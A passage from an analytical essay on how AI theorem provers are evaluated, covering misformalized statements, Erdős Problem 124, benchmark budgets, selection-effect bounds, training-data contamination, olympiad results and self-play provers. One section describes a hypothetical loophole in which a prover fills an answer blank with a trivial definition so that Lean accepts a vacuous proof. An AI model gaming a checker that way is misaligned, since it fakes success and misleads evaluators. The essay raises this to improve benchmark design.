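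The same weakness appears when one system both translates a problem and proves its own translation, as Harmonic's prover Aristotle can. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports that Aristotle produced accepted proofs for 97.6% of 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook, but that only 67.3% of its formal statements were correct. The source is an informal online write-up, and the 67.3% figure depends on its author's judgement of the statements.

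Provers can also help find the errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 statements, many of them open research problems, that Google DeepMind maintains in Lean. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof and other provers on the collection to seek both proofs and disproofs. When people inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements. The project has fixed 291 so far. An audit of 100 statements that the team uses for testing found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems and at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable, and three were too weak.

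Checking only the problems that a prover solves catches statements that are too easy, but an error that makes a conjecture harder can stay hidden for years. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, uses statements from an earlier project in which people reviewed all 44 conjectures that an AI system had resolved and found no translation errors. Nobody gave the unsolved conjectures the same check, and the benchmark's developers think at least some of their translations are probably wrong.

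The checking software can fail as well: a fault in Lean once let some invalid proofs count as successes.

### Erdős Problem 124

A statement can match its source exactly and still miss what the author meant. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In November 2025, the theorem prover Aristotle proved Problem 124 from that collection within hours.

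The problem starts from a few whole numbers, each at least 3, and a list of all their powers. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each starting number d, must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the total is ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of different entries in the list.

In the version that Aristotle proved, the list includes the zeroth power of each number, which is 1. For 3, 4 and 7 it begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. A known result, Brown's criterion, says that the entries of such a list can make every positive whole number if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier ones by more than 1. It takes only a few lines to check this condition for an entry x. For each starting number d, let dᵐ be its smallest power that is at least x. The smaller powers of d add up to

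(dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding these sums for all the starting numbers gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x exceeds the earlier entries' total by at most 1, which completes the proof.

The harder version requires the starting numbers to have no common factor. It leaves out the ones and lets the questioner leave out any fixed number of further small powers. Without the ones, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts with 3, so Brown's criterion no longer applies. Aristotle's proof does not settle this version.

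In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Bloom explains that Erdős and three colleagues asked the harder question in a 1996 paper, and that Erdős alone asked the easier one in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. Bloom compares the easier version to a contest problem. He suspects that few people had seriously tried it, and that Erdős may have miswritten the question. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, similarly says that Erdős omitted a key hypothesis.

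Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite the case as a misformalization, but the Lean translation does not seem to be at fault. Bloom confirms that Aristotle answered a question that Erdős asked in at least one source. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. If Erdős did miswrite the problem, an expert in Lean could have compared the statement with his text word by word and found nothing wrong. Noticing the mistake requires knowing the mathematics and the problem's history.

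Bloom usually decides what counts as a solution to one of Erdős's problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Trying to write a problem in Lean can also expose gaps in its wording. Bloom's website added three conditions to Problem 978 after several attempts to formalize it.

These judgements affect how many problems AI is credited with solving. *Formal Conjectures* credits AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof, with nine Erdős problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) count the nine formal statements as seven problems and consider only four of those unambiguously resolved. One of the other three uses the word "density", which has several meanings. The system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under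 a third.

Even a correct proof of the right statement may not be new. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, pointed out in the discussion of Problem 124 that somebody has to check the literature for an earlier solution. Of 100 supposedly open statements in one of the fixed test sets from *Formal Conjectures*, the maintainers have reclassified 17 as solved, and three of those turned out to have been settled in the literature already.

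### Answers, budgets and missing problems

Benchmark designers also have to decide whether to include a problem's answer in its statement, as in miniF2F, or keep it separate, as in PutnamBench. Problem 5 of the 1997 IMO asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers x and y such that x^(y²) = y^x. In the original miniF2F, the prover only has to show that any such pair is (1, 1), (16, 2) or (27, 3). In the v2c version, Ospanov and colleagues replaced the three pairs with a blank, which the prover must fill in with the set of solutions.

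If a problem asks for all pairs that satisfy an equation, and its formal statement leaves the answer blank, a prover could fill the blank with "the set of all pairs that satisfy the equation". The remaining theorem would then be true by definition, and Lean would accept the proof. A human marker would give no credit for this answer, but it is hard to write a formal rule that separates it from a real one. Giving the prover candidate answers avoids this difficulty, but then a person or another system has to do part of the work by coming up with them. For AlphaProof at the 2024 IMO, a language model generated the candidates.

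Adamczewski and Bloom avoid fill-in-the-blank problems by using only conjectures that a model can prove or disprove. One problem in their benchmark is to find how many colours are needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. The benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number, so this problem accounts for three of its 68 items.

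Limits on computing also determine what counts as solved. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each model one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours. Under these limits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. In the same run, GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, probably his oldest problem that was still open. That result does not count towards the score because it cost $405. The software had calculated the model's costs using another model's lower prices, so it let the attempt exceed the limit. The researchers recalculated the costs afterwards.

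They made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. GPT-6 Astra has now resolved five of the conjectures, but the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Like Aleph's 100% on PutnamBench, the higher count does not show what to expect from a fixed budget.

The tools a prover may use can affect its score more than the amount of computing does. On 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, AlphaProof averaged 43.1% with 1,000 simulations per problem and 48.7% with 16,000. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, averaged 38.6% when it had to write each proof in one go, and scored 68% when it could run Lean and revise its work. Readers would learn very little about which of two models is better at mathematics from a table that reported one model's score with Lean and revision and the other's score without them.

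A score also depends on which problems are missing. Buzzard's example is the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem which says that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. In November 2025, Mathlib defined elliptic curves but neither quantity, so anyone who wanted to state the conjecture had to define both first. *Formal Conjectures* adds many missing definitions, but more than half of its statements are still in number theory and combinatorics, partly because of what Mathlib covers and partly because the maintainers favour famous conjectures and Erdős's problems.

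The selection can favour provers in more direct ways. For the collection behind *OEIS Open*, a team had Gemini choose 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, instructing it to pick interesting ones that were also good candidates for automated proving. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of the conjectures in the resulting benchmark. Bloom chose the problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* from 652 open ones by their interest and difficulty, which he calls a very personal and subjective judgement. Seven of his choices concern one of his favourite topics, Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of members have the same sum. A single new idea about such sets could in principle solve several of these problems at once.

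### Machines beside medallists

Newspapers and companies often compare provers with olympiad medallists, which requires another set of scoring rules. Trinh and colleagues compared AlphaGeometry with human contestants on the 30 problems of IMO-AG-30. They divided each contestant's mark on a problem by 7, so 3 marks counted as 0.43 of a problem. AlphaGeometry received 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything less. On this scale the average gold medallist scored 25.9 and AlphaGeometry scored 25. Chervonyi and colleagues made a similar comparison on IMO-AG-50, where the average gold medallist scored 40.9 and AlphaGeometry2 scored 42.

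The scoring of partial solutions favours the humans. A student who solves five of ten problems completely and earns 2 marks on each of the others gets a rescaled score of 5 + 10/7 ≈ 6.4, while a machine that made the same progress would score 5. The rule also penalises small gaps heavily. Duan and colleagues took a whole problem off AlphaGeometry's score for one unproved step, where a human marker might have deducted only a mark or two.

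Other conditions favour the machines. People translated the problems into a formal language for AlphaGeometry and left out the ones that did not fit. Students have four and a half hours for three problems, whereas Google DeepMind's systems took up to three days on some 2024 IMO problems. The "average gold medallist" is also a composite of students from different years, each of whom worked on only a few of these problems. They won their medals for their total marks in all subjects, not for geometry alone. A difference of about one problem either way is therefore too small to show who is better.

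A student could reach the 2026 gold medal boundary of 29 points with four complete solutions and one point on another problem. A prover that gets credit only for complete solutions would need five, since four are worth 28 points.

### What formal checking does settle

Formal checking removes most of the disputes over informal proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems stated in ordinary language. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. They had to weigh novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for minor or major revisions. Such verdicts are subjective, and the organizers must find referees again for every new system. When the problem is stated formally, Lean accepts or rejects a given proof the same way every time, at almost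 no cost.

Formal checking also lets people judge the public statement of a problem before anybody has a proof. Critics can correct a formal statement without knowing whom the correction will help, whereas referees of an informal proof usually know whose it is, or at least what it is meant to achieve, and may disagree about how serious a gap is. When Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, *Formal Conjectures* already contained a Lean statement of the conjecture. A formal disproof of that earlier statement confirmed the result, so the statement could not have been adjusted to suit the counterexample.

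This advantage is greatest for well-known problems that many experts have examined. It is much smaller for the hundreds of thousands of machine-translated statements that provers train on, and for benchmark problems that nobody has read closely since they were entered.

Formal checking can also be too strict. A model may find a correct argument that relies on a standard theorem missing from Mathlib. It then has to prove that theorem in Lean, which can take more work than the argument itself, and it scores nothing if the budget runs out first. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that, for this reason, their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. However, the organizers of lean-eval require only that a solution is correct and passes an automatic checker, so a proof that no human can follow scores the same as an elegant one.

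## Do the scores hold on problems the developers had not seen?

Nearly all the scores so far come from old problems. Such scores can be too high because the model read the problems or their solutions during training (contamination), or because developers picked a version by the same score they then report (the selection effect). Removing old solutions from the training data prevents contamination, but not the selection effect. For example, Chervonyi and colleagues used no human problems in AlphaGeometry2's synthetic data, but they compared its search settings on the IMO problems that make up its main score.

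### How much can choosing a version inflate the score?

Suppose a team tests K versions of a prover on N problems drawn independently from a large population. Version k solves a share sₖ of the N problems and would solve a share pₖ of the whole population. The difference, eₖ = sₖ − pₖ, is the amount by which luck inflates its score, and it is zero on average. For the version the team picks, this inflation can't exceed M, the largest of the K differences, so an upper limit on the average of M is also an upper limit on the average inflation.

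The derivation starts from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about quantities that stay within a fixed range. Each problem counts as 0 or 1, so for any positive number λ, the average of exp(λeₖ) is at most exp(λ²/8N). Writing E for an average, this gives

exp(λ·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ E[exp(λe₁)] + … + E[exp(λe_K)] ≤ K · exp(λ²/8N).

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers is no larger than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

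E[M] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λ/8N.

The right side is smallest when λ = √(8N · ln K), and then

E[M] ≤ √(ln K / 2N).

With 100 versions, the limits for the main test sets are:

| Test set | Problems | Limit on average inflation | In problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AG-30 | 30 | 28 points | 8 |
| IMO-AG-50 | 50 | 21 points | 11 |
| One half of miniF2F | 244 | 10 points | 24 |
| PutnamBench | 672 | 6 points | 39 |

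The number of versions has little effect on the limit. Going from 100 versions to 10,000 raises the limit by only 41%, while quadrupling the test set halves it.

Real inflation is usually well below the limit, which has to cover the worst case. The imagined team at the start, with 12 equally good versions and 40 problems, gained about five problems by luck, while the formula's limit is seven. Inflation also tends to be lower for a real prover because its versions tend to solve the same problems. Suppose that 100 versions all solve the same 20 problems of IMO-AG-30, all fail on another five, and each have an even chance on each of the last five. They solve 22.5 on average and the best can't solve more than 25, so luck adds at most 2.5 problems, compared with the formula's limit of eight. And if one version really is better than the rest, part of its lead is due to skill.

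Developers rarely write down all their versions in advance, however. They look at a result, change something and test again. Ten yes-or-no decisions can lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different final versions, even though the team builds only a few of them. The formula still holds, but with K = 1,024, which allows 26 points on a set of 50 problems. To address this problem, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed in *The reusable holdout* to keep the test set behind a program that adds random noise to its answers and reveals something about the test result only when that result differs noticeably from the one on the training data.

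*Controlling Bias in Adaptive Data Analysis Using Information Theory* (Russo and Zou, 2016) gives a more precise version of the limit, which replaces ln K with the amount of information that the team's choice carries about the test results. Counting versions can therefore mislead. AlphaGeometry's developers used round numbers and software defaults for its learned part, so those choices carried almost no information about IMO-AG-30, however many other settings were possible. Extending a formal language until it can express particular problems carries much more information.

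Studies of other reused test sets are fairly reassuring. For years, researchers in image recognition compared their programs on the same pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new pictures by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, the best-known set, but the programs stayed in almost the same order, which suggests that the leaders did not owe their position to luck with the old pictures. The researchers attribute the drop to the new pictures being slightly harder. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 contests on the platform Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data and the organizers rank them on another. They found little sign of substantial overfitting.

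But ImageNet's old test set has 50,000 pictures, so the formula allows at most 0.7 points of inflation with 100 versions. It allows much more for a set of 30 or 50 problems.

The formula also fits IMO geometry poorly, because it assumes the test problems are a sample from a large population. The IMO set 45 geometry problems between 2000 and 2024, and IMO-AG-50 contains all of them, as 50 statements. AlphaGeometry2 can solve 42 of the 50, which is its exact score on those problems and needs no correction. Its future scores will depend on problems set by new committees, who try not to repeat old ideas and may have different tastes. The formula accounts for bad luck in drawing problems but not for a change in the kind of problems people set. The IMO sets fewer than two geometry problems a year, so waiting for a new set of 30 would take about 17 years.

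### Could the provers have read the solutions?

AlphaProof's developers took precautions against contamination. Besides keeping Lean code out of the pretraining text, Hubert and colleagues removed every document that was too similar to a benchmark problem before they translated the million problems into Lean. They also say that Mathlib, the source of the fine-tuning proofs, does not contain the benchmark problems. (Since an archive attached to Mathlib does contain IMO problems, this depends on the team having left the archive out.)

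The developers acknowledge that the pretraining text, which came from a broad sweep of the web, may have included discussions or solutions of old contest problems in ordinary language. The network would have been trained on any such solution about 50 times. A solution in words is not a Lean proof, but it can contain the idea that makes the proof possible, such as the right substitution. How much such a hint helps probably depends on the problem. It could provide most of what is needed to prove an inequality that depends on one clever step, but very little of what is needed for a combinatorics problem that takes days to formalize.

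The stated precautions don't address another possible leak, through Gemini, which writes variants of the target problem during test-time training. Gemini's training data surely includes material about famous IMO problems, so Gemini could propose a lemma from a published solution as a variant, and AlphaProof would then train on exactly the step it needs. This could have raised the scores with test-time training on old problems, but not the scores from search alone. Nobody has published a test of this. One way to test it would be to have the variants written by a model whose training data ends before the contest.

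The risk is smaller in geometry, because AlphaGeometry's model was not trained on any human-written mathematics. One of AlphaGeometry2's models had earlier training on mathematics that could have included old solutions, but on its own it did no better than the others.

Many newer provers start from general language models, which were trained on far more text. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical language model from Alibaba, the first 60% of the text of exercises from the MATH dataset. The model completed 54.6% of the exercises word for word, but none of the problems that appeared after its release. This is strong evidence that the MATH exercises were in its training data. MATH supplies more than half of miniF2F, and the developers of Kimina-Prover started from a larger model in the same family. But the results are weaker evidence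 that the exercises' presence in the training data raised miniF2F scores, because the model had memorized English text, and most of these exercises are easy enough that a good prover doesn't need to remember the solution.

One way to look for memorization is to alter a problem so that a remembered proof no longer fits. In *Ineq-Comp*, Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025) did this with elementary inequalities, for example by duplicating the variables. A doubled version of x² + y² ≥ 2xy would be

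a² + b² + c² + d² ≥ 2ab + 2cd.

A person sees at once that these are the same inequality. Most of the Lean provers the researchers tested did far worse on the altered problems than on the originals. The small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 declined less than the others, but its score with 32 attempts still fell by about 20%.

Some of this drop would occur even without memorization. If a prover writes whole proofs and gets the simple inequality right in 5% of its attempts, it will succeed at least once in 32 attempts 81% of the time. If the doubled version requires two such arguments to be right in the same attempt, the chance per attempt falls to 0.25%, and the chance of success in 32 attempts falls to 8%. A person can avoid this problem by proving each half separately and keeping the half that works, as newer provers do when they divide a theorem into lemmas. But chance can't explain the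 whole drop, because the provers still did poorly when the researchers put proofs of the separate parts in the prompt and the provers only had to combine them. Whether or not they had memorized anything, their skill was narrower than their scores on familiar inequalities suggested.

### Older problems that developers used less

Trinh and colleagues also tested AlphaGeometry on 231 geometry problems from textbooks, regional olympiads and other sources, including some famous theorems. It solved all but three (98.7%). Hand-written heuristics solved 92.2%, so most of the set is too easy to be a good test. The 18 problems that the heuristics missed are a better one, and AlphaGeometry must have solved at least 15 of them.

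Duplicates in the training data can also come from the program that generates it rather than from people. AlphaGeometry's generator rediscovered nearly 20 known problems. Even if all of them are among the 231 in the set, removing them lowers the score only from 98.7% to 98.6%.

In an appendix to their paper, Chervonyi and colleagues report a harder test of AlphaGeometry2, using 30 statements of geometry problems that were shortlisted for the IMO but not chosen by the jury. They picked these from the difficult end of the shortlists. AlphaGeometry2 solved 20 of them (67%), compared with 42 of the 50 IMO statements (84%).

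The drop could come from the harder problems, a selection effect on the IMO set, or both. Chance alone could fairly easily produce a gap of this size, since the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. But if the shortlist set leaves out problems that the language cannot express, the right comparison is with the 44 IMO problems that it can express. AlphaGeometry2 solved 95% of those, which makes the gap 28 points, or about three standard errors. Difficulty is still a more likely cause than selection, because the team picked the shortlist problems for being hard and the search settings made little difference to the IMO score. Separating the two would require comparing shortlist and IMO problems of equal difficulty, perhaps using human ratings like those Duan and colleagues collected.

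The original AlphaGeometry scored low in tests by the TongGeometry and HAGeo developers, but the conditions of both tests put it at a disadvantage, so these results are weak evidence that its reported scores were inflated.

### The 2024 olympiad

A new contest avoids most of these difficulties because nobody can train a prover on problems that don't exist yet or adjust it to them. Before the organizers of the 2024 IMO released the problems, Google DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed all its settings. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers had agreed to mark any solutions by the official rules.

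Experts then wrote the five non-geometry problems in Lean by hand. The judges had said they cared about solving the formal problems, not translating them. Problem 5, in combinatorics, was so awkward to express in Lean that the experts' first attempts failed, and they had no correct version by the end of the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator got Problems 1, 2 and 6 right, the same three that AlphaProof later solved.

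Four of the five problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1, for example, asks for all real numbers α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. The answer is the even whole numbers. For each such problem, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro propose 500 candidates, using a Python interpreter and some hand-written examples. The right answer was among them every time.

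AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. According to Hubert and colleagues, it eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. Wrong answers to Problem 1 are easy to refute. For example, "all whole numbers" fails for α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 is odd. Problem 6 asks for the smallest c such that, for every function f satisfying a certain condition, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The answer is 2. Refuting a larger candidate means proving that there are never more than two values, and refuting 1 means finding a function that produces two. Doing both would solve the whole problem, so a quick search had little chance of narrowing the list.

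AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time training to prove each of Problems 1, 2 and 6. Its settings were frozen during the contest, but Google DeepMind confirms that its network kept training on variants of the contest problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem in under 30 seconds once it had the formal statement. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

The judges gave full marks to AlphaProof's three proofs, and the four solutions together earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Of the 609 contestants, 58 won gold and only five solved Problem 6.

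AlphaProof's best solve rates on old IMO problems are 72.6% in algebra, 75.7% in number theory and 20.3% in combinatorics. At those rates, it would be expected to solve 2.6 of the contest's five problems in these subjects (two in algebra, one in number theory and two in combinatorics), and it solved three. This shows no sign of inflation, but five problems are a very weak test. If the problems are independent, a prover with those rates has a 56% chance of solving at least three, and a prover with half those rates still has a 10% chance. The published benchmark scores also come from a slightly different version of AlphaProof than the one that entered the contest. The result makes it unlikely that contamination explains most of AlphaProof's benchmark score, but a test this small would probably not reveal an inflation of ten points.

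### Later contests

Two formal provers did well on the 2025 problems. One was Aristotle, whose developer, Harmonic, posted Lean proofs for five of the six problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Aristotle drafts a proof in words, divides it into lemmas, translates these into Lean and revises the plan when Lean rejects a step. It uses a separate solver for geometry.

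The other was ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which worked alongside Seed-Geometry. Scientific American credits it with four problems and a silver-medal performance, while other accounts credit it with five and a gold. The counts differ because the system found its fifth proof after the contest period had ended. Lean also accepts the late proof, so both counts are correct, but only the lower one can be compared with contestants' medal results.

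It is less clear how much help the provers received. After Meiburg (2025), in *Harmonic*, told other Lean users about the company's announcement, Myers asked whether Aristotle had received the problems in "easy mode", with the answers included, as Harmonic's video seemed to show. Four of the five problems that it solved ask for an answer. In Problem 1, for example, contestants had to find how many of the lines covering a triangular grid of points can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The answer is 0, 1 or 3. A prover given this answer still has to prove that 2 is impossible, but it does not have to work out first that 2 is excluded.

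If Aristotle did have the answers, this probably didn't decide the result. Gemini had guessed every answer it was asked for in 2024, and in 2025 general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI found the answers to the same problems themselves. Both earned 35 of 42 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions (Richard Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, South China Morning Post, 2026). Still, a prover that is given the answer takes an easier test than one that has to find it, and a table of medals doesn't show this difference.

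Chen reports that at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, a language model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, became the first AI model to earn a perfect score. The result is strong evidence about general language models but weak evidence about formal provers. It is unclear which formal provers attempted the 2026 problems or how they did.

The Putnam competition of December 2025 provides a better-timed test of a Lean prover. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) says that an official proctor sent the company each half of the exam after that half had begun. AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve problems in Lean before the exam ended and the other four later. Solving all twelve is quite informative even though the set is small, because a prover that solves 78% of such problems would do this only one time in twenty. In the same month, Aleph solved 95% of PutnamBench, which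 consists of old Putnam problems, so the new problems do not seem to have been much harder for the best provers than old ones.

Selection can still bias results like these, because a company chooses whether to announce them. If ten equally good teams try an IMO and only the best one publishes, the formula with K = 10 and N = 6 allows an average inflation of up to 44 percentage points, or 2.6 problems. The real figure is surely lower, since the teams find the same problems hard. But the only safeguard is for teams to register before the contest and publish whatever happens. Google DeepMind's agreement with its judges in 2024 partly did this. Harmonic announced its result on 28 July 2025, almost two weeks after the contest papers. Anyone can check its proofs, but readers have to rely on the company for how long they took and how many attempts were made.

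Scores on the new contests show that these provers do more than repeat solutions they have read, and that tuning on old human problems can produce ability that carries over to new ones. But the new problems come from the same tradition as the old ones, so the scores can't show how far that ability extends. The people who propose the problems grew up on old olympiads, and juries still look for short statements and elementary solutions.

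The provers' weakness in combinatorics also shows up on new problems. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems in 2024, as its benchmark scores would predict. The only 2025 problem that neither Aristotle nor Seed-Prover solved was also in combinatorics. The task was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid to leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column.

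## What happens when contest problems are no longer the target or the test?

Andy Jiang imagined a prover that would start from Lean's library alone. A few researchers have built provers that start without even the library. Others have kept the existing provers but tested them on graduate algebra and open questions instead of contest problems.

### Exercises made from axioms alone

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a prover that makes up its own exercises. The researchers gave it the axioms of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), the arithmetic of natural numbers, or group theory, one subject at a time. A single language model states the conjectures, chooses the proof steps and estimates whether it can find a proof. The model starts with random weights, so it has no initial knowledge of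 mathematics or any human language.

Minimo starts with a randomly initialized model, which would write gibberish without constraints. A program therefore lists the symbols that could come next in a well-formed conjecture, and the model picks one of them. The first conjectures are well-formed, but Minimo proves only 10 to 20% of them because the rest are false or too hard.

Failed proof searches still provide training examples for Minimo. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 can't succeed, but it may derive 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then relabels those steps as a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, and the model learns from it both as a proof and as an example of a true statement. Without this relabelling, Minimo ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

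To steer the model towards conjectures that are hard but provable, the program uses the probability the model assigned to each proof before training on it. It labels the 10% of statements with the least probable proofs "hard", the 50% with the most probable proofs "trivial", and the rest "easy". The model trains on the labelled statements, so the program can prompt it for hard ones in the next round. As the prover improves, the model has to find new statements to meet the same standard.

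Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures in each subject. The proofs that Minimo found for its own conjectures grew longer:

| Subject | Average steps, first round | Average steps, last round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5.00 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

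Longer proofs don't mean deeper mathematics, though. In group theory, e stands for the element that changes nothing when multiplied with another. The conjecture with the nine-step proof says that if e = (g⁻¹)², then

e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Replacing (g⁻¹)² with e turns both sides into products of e with itself, so both equal e. The statement is hard for Minimo only because every small simplification takes a separate step. Minimo cannot save a result to reuse as a lemma, and Poesia and colleagues found that it makes conjectures harder mostly by making them longer and more complicated.

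Proof length and difficulty therefore couldn't show whether Minimo was learning anything that people would value. To test this, the researchers used 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which Kevin Buzzard made to teach people Lean. Minimo never trained on these theorems, but it proved more of them after each round. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m rather than n.

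The researchers chose levels of the game that need no earlier lemmas, because Minimo has none to use. As with AlphaGeometry's 30 test problems, people fitted the test to what the system could attempt.

### A prover that builds its own library

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, address Minimo's lack of lemmas. Their agent works only in propositional logic and starts with three axioms:

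1. A → (B → A)
2. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
3. (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

Its one rule of inference, modus ponens, derives Y from X and X → Y. With so little to work with, even "A implies A" needs a proof. Putting A → A for B and A for C in the second axiom gives

(A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)).

The part before the main arrow is an instance of the first axiom, so modus ponens gives (A → (A → A)) → (A → A). The part before the main arrow in this new formula is also an instance of the first axiom, so a second use of modus ponens gives A → A. The proof takes five actions, three to introduce axioms and two to apply modus ponens. An agent that had to repeat them whenever it needed A → A would make little progress.

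The agent records every theorem that its searches reach, even if it was looking for a different one. After each generation of training, a program chooses some of these theorems for the library. It first removes special cases, so (A → B) → (A → B) goes because A → A covers it. It then ranks the others by

(m + 1)/(n + 2),

where n is the number of times the agent tried to prove the theorem again and m is the number of times it succeeded. The lowest scores come first. A theorem with no successes in eight attempts gets 0.1, and one with seven gets 0.8. The best candidates are thus general theorems that the agent once found but can't reliably find again. Each one that enters the library becomes a single action, like an axiom.

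The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems and proved some benchmark problems that people had written. Ota and colleagues also gave its theorems to general language models as lemmas, and the models' proofs improved. This improvement is better evidence that the theorems are useful than their number is, because a simple program can produce endless true statements in propositional logic, checking each one by trying every combination of true and false.

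The training used no human problems, but people still chose the axioms and decided what makes a theorem useful. Both Minimo and this agent were also still tested on human problems. Ota and colleagues report that in 2025 Kasriel and colleagues instead had a language model judge whether the discovered theorems looked useful. But a language model learns what looks useful from human writing, so its judgments still depend on human taste, though less explicitly than a list of human theorems does.

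### Self-play close to human problems

The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) works in Lean and is much stronger, but it relies much more on human mathematics. Dong and Ma (2025) built it from an earlier version of DeepSeek's prover. A single model both proposes conjectures and tries to prove them.

The conjecturer first learns from pairs of theorems that appear in the same Mathlib file and whose proofs use the same lemma. Given the lemma and the first theorem with its proof, the model learns to produce the second, and so learns which theorems human mathematicians put together in a library.

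Self-play then starts from LeanWorkbook, a collection of machine-translated problems. In each round, the conjecturer receives problems the prover has already solved, each with a lemma from its proof, and proposes a related statement for each one. The prover makes 32 attempts at each selected conjecture and at each LeanWorkbook problem it has not yet solved. A conjecture can become a training example for the conjecturer if between one and eight of the 32 attempts succeed, the proof uses the lemma and the statement passes a filter for elegance. The selection also favours conjectures that resemble the unsolved human problems.

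One LeanWorkbook problem says that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. From this the conjecturer produced

(1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1,

which is harder but has a similar proof. Another problem says that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1. The conjecturer turned this into the claim that the remainder is at most 1, which is odd, since the original already shows that the remainder is 0.

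Such exercises help because plain expert iteration runs out of successes to learn from. At one point in Dong and Ma's run in Isabelle, another proof assistant, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unsolved LeanWorkbook problems succeeded. The prover solved at least 47% of the generated conjectures. The same partly trained models improved more slowly when the researchers switched them to plain expert iteration than they did with self-play.

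In Lean, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and solved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with about 13% for the best earlier system, which used expert iteration. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unsolved problems by hand and judged 13 of them unprovable. If the same share of all the unsolved problems is unprovable, only about 54% of LeanWorkbook can be proved, and STP solved roughly half of the provable problems.

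With 3,200 attempts per problem, STP solved 65.0% of miniF2F's test half, up from 53.3% for the model it started from. On ProofNet's undergraduate problems, the score rose only from 21.0% to 23.9%. The gain may be smaller partly because these problems are harder, but it is also what one would expect if self-play mostly improves a prover on problems similar to its seeds.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* helps to explain why seeds matter. This 2026 paper treats theorems as points in a network with links between related ones. A simplified conjecturer moves from a theorem x to a linked theorem y with probability

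P(x, y) = w(x, y) / Σ w(x, z),

where w is the strength of a link, equal in both directions, and the sum runs over all theorems z linked to x. The paper proves conditions under which a prover with such a conjecturer keeps learning to prove more theorems, and these include an assumption about how well connected the network is.

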